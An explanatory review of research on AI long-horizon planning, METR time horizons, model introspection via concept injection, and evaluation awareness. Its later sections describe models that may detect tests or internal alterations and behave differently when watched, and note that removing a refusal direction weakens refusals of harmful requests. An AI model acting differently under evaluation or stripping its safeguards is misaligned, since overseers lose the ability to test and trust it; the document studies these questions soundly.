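To find out where planning comes from, researchers need to control everything a model has learned, which they can't do if it was trained on the web. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on invented crafting games, whose recipes the models could learn only from the training data. In each task, the model had to make a target item from a set of materials, some of them useless. Most targets required intermediate items, which the model had to make first using other recipes. Short tasks took one to five steps, middle-length tasks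 six to eight, and long tasks nine or more.

They then varied how many of the longer examples were in the training data, while keeping the number of training steps the same. The scores below are the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Examples in the training data | Middle-length tasks solved | Long tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks only | 0.8% | 0% |
| Short, plus 5% of the middle-length ones | 51.9% | 1.3% |
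| Short and middle-length, plus 5% of the long ones | 47.3% | 11.5% |
| Short and middle-length, plus half of the long ones | 90.0% | 78.5% |

The model trained only on short tasks solved 93% of them, so it could do individual steps, but it almost never combined them into a longer plan. Adding a small number of middle-length examples was enough for it to solve middle-length tasks. Long tasks required more examples. Training on 5% of the long examples raised success to only 11.5%, and the model did well only after training on half of them.

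The results are somewhat irregular. A model trained on all the short and middle-length examples succeeded in 88% of its attempts at middle-length tasks, while one also trained on 5% of the long examples succeeded in only 42%. Chance differences between runs may explain some of this gap. The experiment shows that knowing every step is not enough for a model to produce long plans, at least at this scale, but it did not test whether a larger model would have combined the short skills by itself.

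The form of the training examples also mattered. Some models learned from examples that included reasoning about the recipes and missing ingredients before each action, while others learned from the actions alone. On long tasks, the models trained with reasoning succeeded 46 percentage points more often. The models trained on actions alone improved faster at first, so a developer who stopped training early might have preferred the worse method.

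Poor demonstrations greatly harmed model performance. Men and colleagues trained models on a mix of good demonstrations and ones in which materials were chosen without working out what was needed. They then tried two kinds of post-training. One rewarded a model only for making the target item. In the other, a stronger teacher model scored every token of the student's own attempts. The table gives average success over tasks of all lengths, and the change in percentage points after post-training.

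| Demonstrations in pretraining | Success before | Rewards on short tasks | Rewards on long tasks | Teacher on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four good types | 79.3% | +0.1 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Four good and four poor types | 26.1% | +10.0 | +12.3 | +15.1 |
| Four good and eight poor types | 15.2% | +7.4 | −1.6 | +18.6 |

When the demonstrations were all good, post-training had almost nothing to add. With an equal mixture of good and poor demonstrations, both methods worked. With mostly poor demonstrations, training with rewards failed on long tasks because the model almost never succeeded and so had almost nothing to learn from. The teacher still helped because it could identify the good steps in a failed attempt. However, Men and colleagues used an ideal teacher, which developers trying to surpass the best existing models don't have.

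Men and colleagues think the models had already learned good ways of planning in pretraining but rarely used them, and that post-training, where it worked, made the models use them more often rather than giving them a new ability. Tests can miss this kind of potential, as with citrate use in *E. coli*. A pretrained model might fail at every long task and still need only a little further training to succeed.

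### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the best-known measure of AI performance on long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task six times, using a scaffold that METR chooses after trying the model on a separate set of tasks.

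METR fits a curve for the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t:

P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate s is h(1/s − 1)^(1/β) (METR, 2026).

An AI's time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it would take a capable person new to the project. Someone who already knew the project would finish sooner. The AI is usually several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task.

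These measurements can be used to check the step-accuracy formula. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. If every minute of a task carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the 80% horizon would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon, which is 44 minutes. The measured 25 minutes is shorter, so GPT-5 was less reliable on fairly short tasks than the formula predicts.

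METR's data suggest why. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The formula treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, but a model may lack a skill that one of them requires. Longer horizons therefore reflect a wider range of skills as well as fewer slips.

By May 2026 the best models' horizons were too long for METR's tasks, which could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours,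 it is more than 17 times GPT-5's horizon of August 2025, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model from late 2025, at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A consistent error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

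### Why the trend sped up

The horizon has been doubling faster since 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days over the longer record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Faisal gives the latest figure as 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Horizons grow a little over threefold a year with a 210-day doubling time and about tenfold with a 110-day one.

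Part of the acceleration may come from the measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires. But GPT-5 was already well past 30 minutes, so this can't explain the fast growth since GPT-5.

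Many forecasters attribute the faster growth in time horizons to reinforcement learning, which developers began using heavily to train models to reason and act at around the time the trend steepened. Before that, horizons had been growing at roughly the same rate as training compute, which Gundlach and colleagues put at about fourfold a year. Horizons then grew much faster than compute. Reinforcement learning could explain this because it initially used a small share of training compute, so developers could increase it many times over without adding much to the total. If this is right, the recent gains depended heavily on training method, and larger pretraining runs alone would not have produced them.

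The timing fits, but other things changed at the same time, including how much computation models used on each task. That increased greatly, partly because reinforcement learning had trained them to reason for longer. ryan_greenblatt pointed out that 2025 had brought no very large jumps despite a large increase in reinforcement learning. Some of those who credited reinforcement learning expected the trend to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large part of training compute. Faisal's figure shows no slowdown by November 2026.

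Better evidence comes from comparing gains across kinds of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Some of METR's new tasks require judgement, and the models were weaker on those. METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If scale were the only cause, we would expect more even gains. But judgement may be harder to learn, so the contrast supports the reinforcement-learning explanation without showing how much of the speed-up reinforcement learning caused.

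### Can a small model catch up?

If training on long tasks matters so much, a fairly small model with the right training might match much larger ones. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, makes this claim for Agents-A1, a model with 35 billion parameters. The team trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B on about 100,000 records of work in research, coding, science and other areas, averaging 45,000 tokens each. Many of the records included tool calls and their results. The team then trained specialist models for different kinds of task and used them as teachers for a single final model.

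The table compares Agents-A1 with the model it started from and with three models that the team says have at least a trillion parameters: Kimi-K2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5.

| Test | Qwen3.5-35B | Agents-A1 | The three larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 61.0 | 75.5 | 83.2 to 84.4 |
| SEAL-0 (web research) | 41.4 | 56.4 | 42.3 to 55.0 |
| GAIA (tasks for a general assistant) | 59.8 | 96.0 | 80.6 to 98.1 |
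| MLE-Bench-Lite (machine-learning competitions) | 24.2 | 43.9 | 62.1 to 72.7 |

Agents-A1 had the best score on five of 16 tests. On three of those, all in science, it could use tools such as web search and code, while the larger models had no tools. A fourth tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, which is not a long task. Its only other lead was 1.4 points, on SEAL-0.

The machine-learning competitions are the hardest test of sustained work, because the model has up to 12 hours to explore a data set, train its own models and submit a result. Agents-A1 won a medal in 43.9% of the competitions, and GPT-5.5 did so in 72.7%. The team suggests that such work depends more on keeping a stable goal, remembering past decisions and not repeating failed experiments. Training closed about 40% of the gap between Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-5.5. That is a large gain with no increase in size, but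 it does not support the claim that a small model can replace a large one on long tasks.

The team also collected many of its training records from other AI systems, which it describes only as "strong" models. If those models were much larger than Agents-A1, scale contributed indirectly to its abilities. In this way, a small model may acquire a skill that only a large one could have developed first.

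### The scaffold's share

METR's time horizons measure a model and its scaffold together. Chen and colleagues report that the same model can complete longer tasks in a better scaffold, but they leave open how much of the ability comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Testing the same model in two scaffolds is one way to find out.

The test ARC-AGI-3 allows such a comparison. It consists of interactive puzzles in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve all of the puzzles, while leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

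Both November tests used the same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the adapted setup accounts for its gain of about 30 points. The adapted setup also put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, where it beat GPT-6.2 Astra. Testing only with the standard setup would have underestimated what GPT-6.2 Astra could do.

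Scores on the standard setup have risen by about 70 points since March, so most of the progress still came from the models. That rise reflects changes in both size and training, and ARC-AGI-3 can't separate their effects. The 30 points also don't measure what scaffolds contribute in general. The adapted setup reached the maximum score, so a harder test might have shown a larger difference. The same setup might also have done little for the March models, which could barely begin to solve the puzzles.

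### What planning depends on

Carrying out a plan seems to be the part of long-horizon ability that depends least on design choices. Larger models completed more steps before failing in both of the families that Sinha and colleagues tested, and the step-accuracy formula gives a reason to expect the same of any design whose errors become rarer with scale. The main precondition is that the model can already do each step. The evidence would be stronger if the two families differed more, but both are transformers trained on large amounts of human text.

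Scale did not stop models from being misled by their own mistakes, but training them to reason did, and removing old answers from the record helped. The ability to stay on track after a mistake therefore depends on design, but not on one particular invention, and both remedies are easy to copy. The running-total experiment could not test whether models can repair a mistake that has already changed something in the world, such as deleting a file.

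Long-horizon planning seems to depend most on training data. In Men and colleagues' games, models had to be trained on some long plans before they could produce them, and rewards helped only if the models already succeeded occasionally. Leading models probably meet this condition through pretraining alone, because the web is full of manuals, project histories and long proofs. Excluding all of these from the training data would be very difficult and make the models much less useful.

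Further training on long tasks is easier to leave out because it is a deliberate step, but someone else can easily add it later. The Shanghai team took a model it had not built and trained it on about 100,000 records of long tasks, then with specialist teachers. This raised the model's success rate in 12-hour competitions from 24% to 44%.

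## Self-modelling: can a model detect its own internal states?

A chatbot's fluent talk about its own thoughts is poor evidence that it has access to them. Its training text contains many descriptions of people's inner lives, so it could produce a convincing one without drawing on anything happening inside it. Self-modelling means having accurate information about oneself, beyond the ability to produce such descriptions. It could be useful, because a model that detected faults in its own workings could report them. It could also make a model harder to test, because researchers often study models by altering them internally, and a model that detected the change might respond differently.

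One kind of self-modelling is predicting one's own behaviour. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the fifth word of a reply they had not yet written, or to predict what they would decide about an ethical dilemma after thinking it through. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. On average, they predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it. But a model may be able to do this without monitoring its internal states. In the same paper, training a small Qwen model to begin its answers to certain prompts with arbitrary words also made it better at predicting its first word, although the training included no prediction questions. The model may have learned a fact about itself, much as people know their own phone numbers.

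To test whether a model can detect its current internal states, researchers need to change those states and check whether the model's reports change too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for calling a report introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes. A model's statement that it is a transformer is accurate but fails the second condition, because the model would say the same thing whatever its internal state. Third, the model must not have inferred the answer from its own earlier output. Fourth, it must have registered the state in some way before describing it, rather than the state simply making a particular word more likely. Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence on this last condition.

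### Injecting a concept

As a model reads, each of its layers passes on a list of numbers for every token. Researchers call these numbers activations. In concept injection, they alter the activations directly and leave the text unchanged. For the concept "bread", the procedure is as follows:

1. Ask the model to talk about bread, and record the activations at one layer just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average activations for the same request about many other words. The result is a vector, v, that represents bread.
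3. Start a new conversation and tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, and will do so in half of the trials.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
5. While the model reads this question and answers it, add the vector to the activations h at the chosen layer, so that h becomes h + αv. The number α sets the strength of the injection.
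6. Run other trials without an injection, and compare the answers.

Adding a "bread" vector to a model's activations may well make it talk about bread, which proves little about whether it can detect its own internal states. But the vector has no obvious connection to the idea of an injection. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

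Lindsey tested nine Claude models on 50 concepts. The two most capable, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and injection strength. Both date from 2025, so current models may do better. The finished models almost never reported an injection when there was none. They often missed weak injections, while strong ones left them fixated on the concept or producing gibberish. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general bias towards yes can't explain its successes.

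The top two results suggest that the ability grows with general capability, but among the other seven models, the ability and general capability were not strongly related. Post-training had a large effect. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" versions, built from the same pretrained networks but post-trained differently, to minimise refusals. Some of these often reported injections that had not happened. Others, including the helpful-only version of Opus 3, reported injections much more often when they had happened than when they had not. The pretrained models without any post-training raised many false alarms, and none could distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one.

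### The training stage that matters

Anthropic does not publish the intermediate versions of its models, so outsiders could not find out which part of post-training was responsible. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) repeated the experiment on open models, mainly Google's Gemma3-27B. The pretrained version reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and in about 40% of trials with one, so its answers did not distinguish between the two. The post-trained version never reported an injection when there was none, and it still detected some of the real ones.

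They looked for the change in OLMo-3.1-32B, because its developer publishes a copy from each stage of training. After pretraining, this model went through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate example answers, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), and finally reinforcement learning. The pretrained and fine-tuned copies raised many false alarms and could not distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. After DPO, false alarms fell to about zero, and the model still detected a moderate share of the injections.

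DPO uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other. For a request x, a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, training minimises

−log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here p is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and p₀ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy made before DPO began. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy. The model therefore learns from the difference between two answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning gives it only one answer to copy.

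Macar and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned OLMo copy in various ways on 5,000 of these pairs. The score is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points.

| Further training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| Another contrastive method, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | +14.3 |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
| DPO applied directly to the pretrained model | +8.4 |
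| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| Imitating the better answers | −13.5 |
| Imitating the better answers, with a penalty for drifting | −15.6 |
| Imitating the worse answers | −16.2 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

A negative score means the model reported injections more often when there were none. DPO and imitation used the same better answers, but DPO scored +14.4 and imitation scored −13.5. The contrast with worse answers seems to have made the difference. The frozen copy was not essential, and a penalty for drifting did not help imitation.

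The subject of the answers mattered much less. When the researchers left out any one subject area, the score stayed between +8.3 and +14.2, and training on a single area gave between +3.8 and +14.9. So the ability looks like a by-product of training for something else, much as the *gltA* mutation incidentally helped Lenski's bacteria use citrate.

Even after standard DPO, OLMo both detected and named the concept in only 7.0% of injected trials. The researchers also got above-chance detection by applying DPO to the pretrained Gemma3-27B, but they could not explain why contrastive training has this effect.

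### How a default "no" gives way

To see how detection works inside Gemma3-27B, Macar and colleagues used transcoders, separately trained tools that approximate part of a network and break its activity into many simpler features. They describe a two-stage circuit. Soon after the injection, large numbers of features called "evidence carriers" respond to particular kinds of disturbance. One that normally responds to geological terms, for instance, becomes more active when the injected concept is granite. Each has only a small effect, but together they suppress "gate" features in later layers. The gates are most active when there is no injection, and they push the model towards answering no. Suppressing them allows the model to answer yes.

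To test this account, the researchers reset the leading gates to their values from trials without an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected trials into trials without an injection, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of them. Resetting the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate. That gate responded much more weakly to injections in the pretrained model, which suggests that post-training developed part of the circuit.

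A simpler explanation, that some concept vectors point in a direction that makes the model say yes, can't account for all the results. If it did, the opposite vector should make the model say no. The researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors, then the opposite of that difference. In 23.3% of pairs, the model reported an injection both times.

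Other models have a roughly similar arrangement. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models at one of ten marked words, then asked each model to pick the affected word or answer "none". In each model, one group of attention heads influenced whether it reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it chose. The models found the right word in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten. Some models were prone to false alarms. With shuffled digits as labels, the Llama model correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

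Finding such heads in three model families is some evidence of convergence, but all three are transformers with broadly similar training. The details may also differ between tasks, since Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head mattered much in their task.

### Signals that do not reach the answer

Earlier research found that a model's refusals depend largely on one direction in its activations, and that removing it makes the model much less likely to refuse harmful requests. Macar and colleagues suspected that training models to refuse also teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the refusal direction from Gemma3-27B, its detection rate at one injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model both detected and named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

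They also trained a single vector to add to the network's activations at one layer. Adding it raised the detection rate by about 75 percentage points on concepts left out of the vector's training, without causing any false alarms. The finished model could evidently detect much more than its ordinary answers suggested. Post-training seems to have made reliable detection possible but also discouraged the model from reporting what it detects.

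A model's activations can contain a signal even when its answer barely changes. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first part of a conversation and stopped before asking about it, so the model could detect the injection only from what remained of its earlier activations. When they asked a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. But when they converted the activations of intermediate layers into word probabilities, they found a clear signal that peaked around layers 58 to 62 of 64 and then faded.

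Adding a document that explained how a model might detect an injection raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9% in trials with an injection, and to only 0.8% in trials without one. The same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. The Qwen model's best result, 84%, came from a vaguely worded question preceded by meaningless filler text. A low score with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

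### What are the models detecting?

Models can detect a change in their internal states more easily than they can identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%, with no false alarms. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer.

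Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance without access to its content, and then make up a plausible answer. They think that when a model names the right concept, it does so because the injection makes it more likely to say that word. To test this, they had the model say the concept's name earlier in the conversation, and found that this improved its ability to name the concept much more than its ability to detect the injection.

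Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. They could often tell from the Qwen model's later layers which of nine concepts they had injected. This worked almost every time for "programming" but never for "cats" or "bread". However, the injection itself may have made the right option more likely, so the results do not show that the model recognised the concept as injected.

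The detection results have weaknesses too. At many layers, Lederman and Mahowald's Qwen model was as likely to report an injection when they asked about a different model as when they asked about Qwen itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed in 29% of answers that it could feel it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a bias toward answering yes does not explain the whole effect.

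Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that models may be detecting that something is odd, but not that the oddity is internal. They added a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its activations alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections. Even when "the text was manipulated" was one of the options, the models could not reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injection.

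Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent something about its own representations. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold could detect injections very well, but few people would say it was introspecting. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an unusual internal change counts as introspective access if the report depends on the change and is not just a direct translation of it into words. They disagree mostly about the definition. The distinction matters for people who hope to learn a model's reasons by asking it, because detecting a disturbance is very different from explaining a decision. It matters less for safety tests that alter activations, since a model could change its behaviour after detecting something odd without knowing what it was.

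### More ability or more caution?

Yes-or-no questions can be a completely misleading test of whether small models detect their internal states. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found that injecting thoughts into Llama-3.1-8B made it more inclined to say yes to everything, including whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and injection strength, the shift towards yes was almost identical for the question about injected thoughts and these control questions, with a correlation of 0.999.

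A better test is to disturb one of several sentences and ask the model which one, because a bias towards answering yes can't help it. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) used ten sentences and reported high accuracy when the injection was at an early layer. On tests of this kind, the ability appears before any post-training. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues added random noise to the activations for one of two sentences, or set some of those activations to zero at random. These disturbances have no meaning, so they can't prompt a model to say a particular word. All eight models in the main test found the altered sentence at least 80% of the time when the disturbance was strong enough. The pretrained copy of OLMo-3.1-32B could do it too, almost perfectly when the researchers counted only the two permitted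 answers.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) tracked how well OLMo 3 32B could identify which of nine sentences had been altered as its pretraining progressed. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's activations. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was still guessing. By the end of pretraining, the model was right 89.6% of the time. The classifier scored 37.2% even on a network with random weights, well above the 11% expected by chance. The disturbance is therefore detectable in the activations even before training, and pretraining is enough for a model to learn to report where it was. However, the model's accuracy depended heavily on the layer, falling to 37.7% when the researchers injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

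Another test by Fornasiere and colleagues complicates the finding about DPO. They asked OLMo a yes-or-no question about a single sentence. The pretrained copy answered at random, but the fine-tuned copy said yes more often as the disturbance grew stronger, so the model had some ability to detect it before DPO. DPO then made the model say no more often, including to unrelated questions with no clear answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads. The researchers conclude that DPO made the model more cautious about saying yes without making it less sensitive to the disturbance.

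Greater caution about saying yes could in principle explain much of the improvement that Macar and colleagues measured. Suppose a model says yes whenever an internal score passes a cutoff, and that scores without an injection follow a bell curve. Injecting some concepts raises the score and injecting others lowers it, so that the average stays the same but the standard deviation doubles. If the cutoff is half of the original standard deviation below the average, the model says yes in 69% of trials without an injection and 60% of trials with one, a difference of −9 points. Now suppose training moves the cutoff to 1.5 original standard deviations above the average but gives the model no new information. The figures become 7% and 23%, a difference of +16 points, so a yes is now evidence of an injection.

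The weaker gate in the pretrained Gemma model doesn't show which explanation is correct, because greater caution could consist of a stronger default "no". The two experiments also used different disturbances. To separate the explanations, researchers could test how well the probability of "yes" distinguishes injected trials from others across all cutoffs, before and after DPO. Under either explanation, a model needs something like preference training before its yes-or-no answers are reliable.

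### Training small models to do it

Without special training, larger models are generally better at locating an injection, at least within the Llama family. Hahami and colleagues tested whether Llama models could identify which of five sentences an injection had been applied to, using the best layer and strength for each model. The model with 1 billion parameters did no better than the 20% expected by chance, while those with 3 billion and 8 billion scored about 65% and 88%.

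But training can make up for a lack of size. The researchers injected concepts into the 1-billion-parameter model and trained it to identify which sentence had been altered. Its accuracy on ten sentences, averaged over many layers and strengths, rose from 9.6% to 60.6%. The larger models reached only 34.7% and 28.3% after the same training. When the training used random noise instead of concepts, the smallest model reached no more than 14.9%.

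The gains transferred only partly to another task, judging which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The smallest model's average score rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which is barely above chance, although the model was always right at the best settings. So it learned something broader than the task it had practised, but this does not show that it can report on its reasoning or goals.

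Models can also be trained to answer the original question reliably. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to detect injections. The best model detected 95.5% of injections on new concepts, with no false alarms, and named the concept in 71.2% of cases. Training did not make the models better at resisting injections, and on tests of factual knowledge and safety, injections changed their behaviour more than before training.

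### A method that nearly everyone uses

This ability can therefore come from supervised training on examples about injections as well as from preference training. Developers have little reason to include such examples in ordinary training, but they have good reasons to train on comparisons between better and worse answers, which makes chatbots more helpful and better behaved. Almost all of them do this with DPO or a similar method. As a result, an ability that depends on a particular kind of training has appeared in models from several companies, apparently without any of them needing to aim for it.

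Comparing copies of OLMo from different stages of training suggests that reliable yes-or-no detection of a disturbance is conditionally convergent, with preference training as its usual precondition. Someone who looked only at finished chatbots could easily miss this and conclude that the ability comes with scale, because those models have already had preference training. Locating a disturbance requires only pretraining, which is an earlier and more general precondition.

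It is less clear whether reliable detection requires DPO specifically. Reinforcement learning also makes better answers more likely and worse ones less likely, so it might have the same effect. The published copies of OLMo can't be used to test this, because their reinforcement learning came after DPO. The preference pairs used in DPO can consist entirely of answers from other models, so these results don't directly support the earlier conjecture that situational awareness depends on a model learning from its own actions.

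A developer could try to keep a model from learning to detect its own internal states reliably by avoiding every kind of contrastive training, but the resulting chatbot would probably be less useful. If the developer released the weights, anyone could train the model on examples of injections, as Hahami and colleagues did with a model of only 1 billion parameters.

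## Recognising a test: three studies that disagree about model size

Developers test a model before release, assuming it will behave much the same way afterwards. That assumption is weaker if the model can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2025, Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for deception, found low rates of deception in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), Apollo could not rule out that evaluation awareness was part of the reason.

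In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how often 35 open models complied with 200 harmful requests, with and without various added statements. On average, the models complied 18.0% of the time with no added statement, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. These two opposite cues had almost the same effect, so a change in behaviour is a poor measure of whether a model has recognised a test.

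### Probes, direct questions and AUROC

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a prompt or conversation and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. The other main method uses a probe, a simple calculation on the model's activations. Researchers typically build one from about 200 pairs of short texts, in which one text of each pair implies a test and the other implies real use. At each layer, they subtract the average activations for real use from the average for tests, which gives a direction v. They score a new prompt by measuring how far each token's activations a₁, …, a_T point along v, and averaging:

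s = (a₁·v + … + a_T·v)/T

Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well these scores separate tests from real use. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. A value of 0.3 is as informative as 0.7, because reversing the ranking turns one into the other.

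All three studies used probes on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 collection that includes 200 prompts labelled as tests and 200 labelled as real use. With that many prompts, a single probe that could not distinguish the two kinds would usually score between about 0.44 and 0.56.

### The claimed power law

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported results for 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They took the best layer of each model and measured how far its AUROC was from 0.5. This distance, d, appeared to follow a power law in the number of parameters, N:

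d = |AUROC − 0.5| ≈ aN^b, with b greater than 0

They concluded that developers could use the law to forecast evaluation awareness in larger models. The law can't hold indefinitely, because d can't exceed 0.5, but it could be useful over a limited range.

The evidence for it is thin. Outside the Qwen family, the paper names only ten models: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one GPT-OSS model. Two sizes can show whether a score rises or falls, but not the shape of the curve. Of these families, only Gemma 3 had more than two sizes, and its largest model, with 27 billion parameters, was an outlier.

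Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of the main analysis, citing its unusual pattern across layers and earlier reports that Qwen models had been trained on some benchmarks. Their appendix shows that the Qwen models' scores did not rise with size. The exclusion may have been justified, but it also removed the family that fitted the law worst.

### More sizes from each family

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2. Manek used probes and direct questions on the same 400 prompts.

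| Model | Parameters (billions) | Best probe AUROC | Direct questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7% |
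| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 51.5% |

The Qwen scores rise, fall and partly recover. In Gemma 2, both measures fall steadily with size. A Llama model with only 1 billion parameters has the highest probe score, but it did no better than guessing when asked directly and gave a usable answer only 60% of the time.

With 400 prompts, each probe score could easily be off by 0.05 either way. Qwen's fall from 0.792 to 0.690 is therefore probably real, but the difference between the two largest Qwen models may well be noise. The largest Gemma model's score of 0.586 is close to what a useless probe might reach by chance at its best layer out of several dozen.

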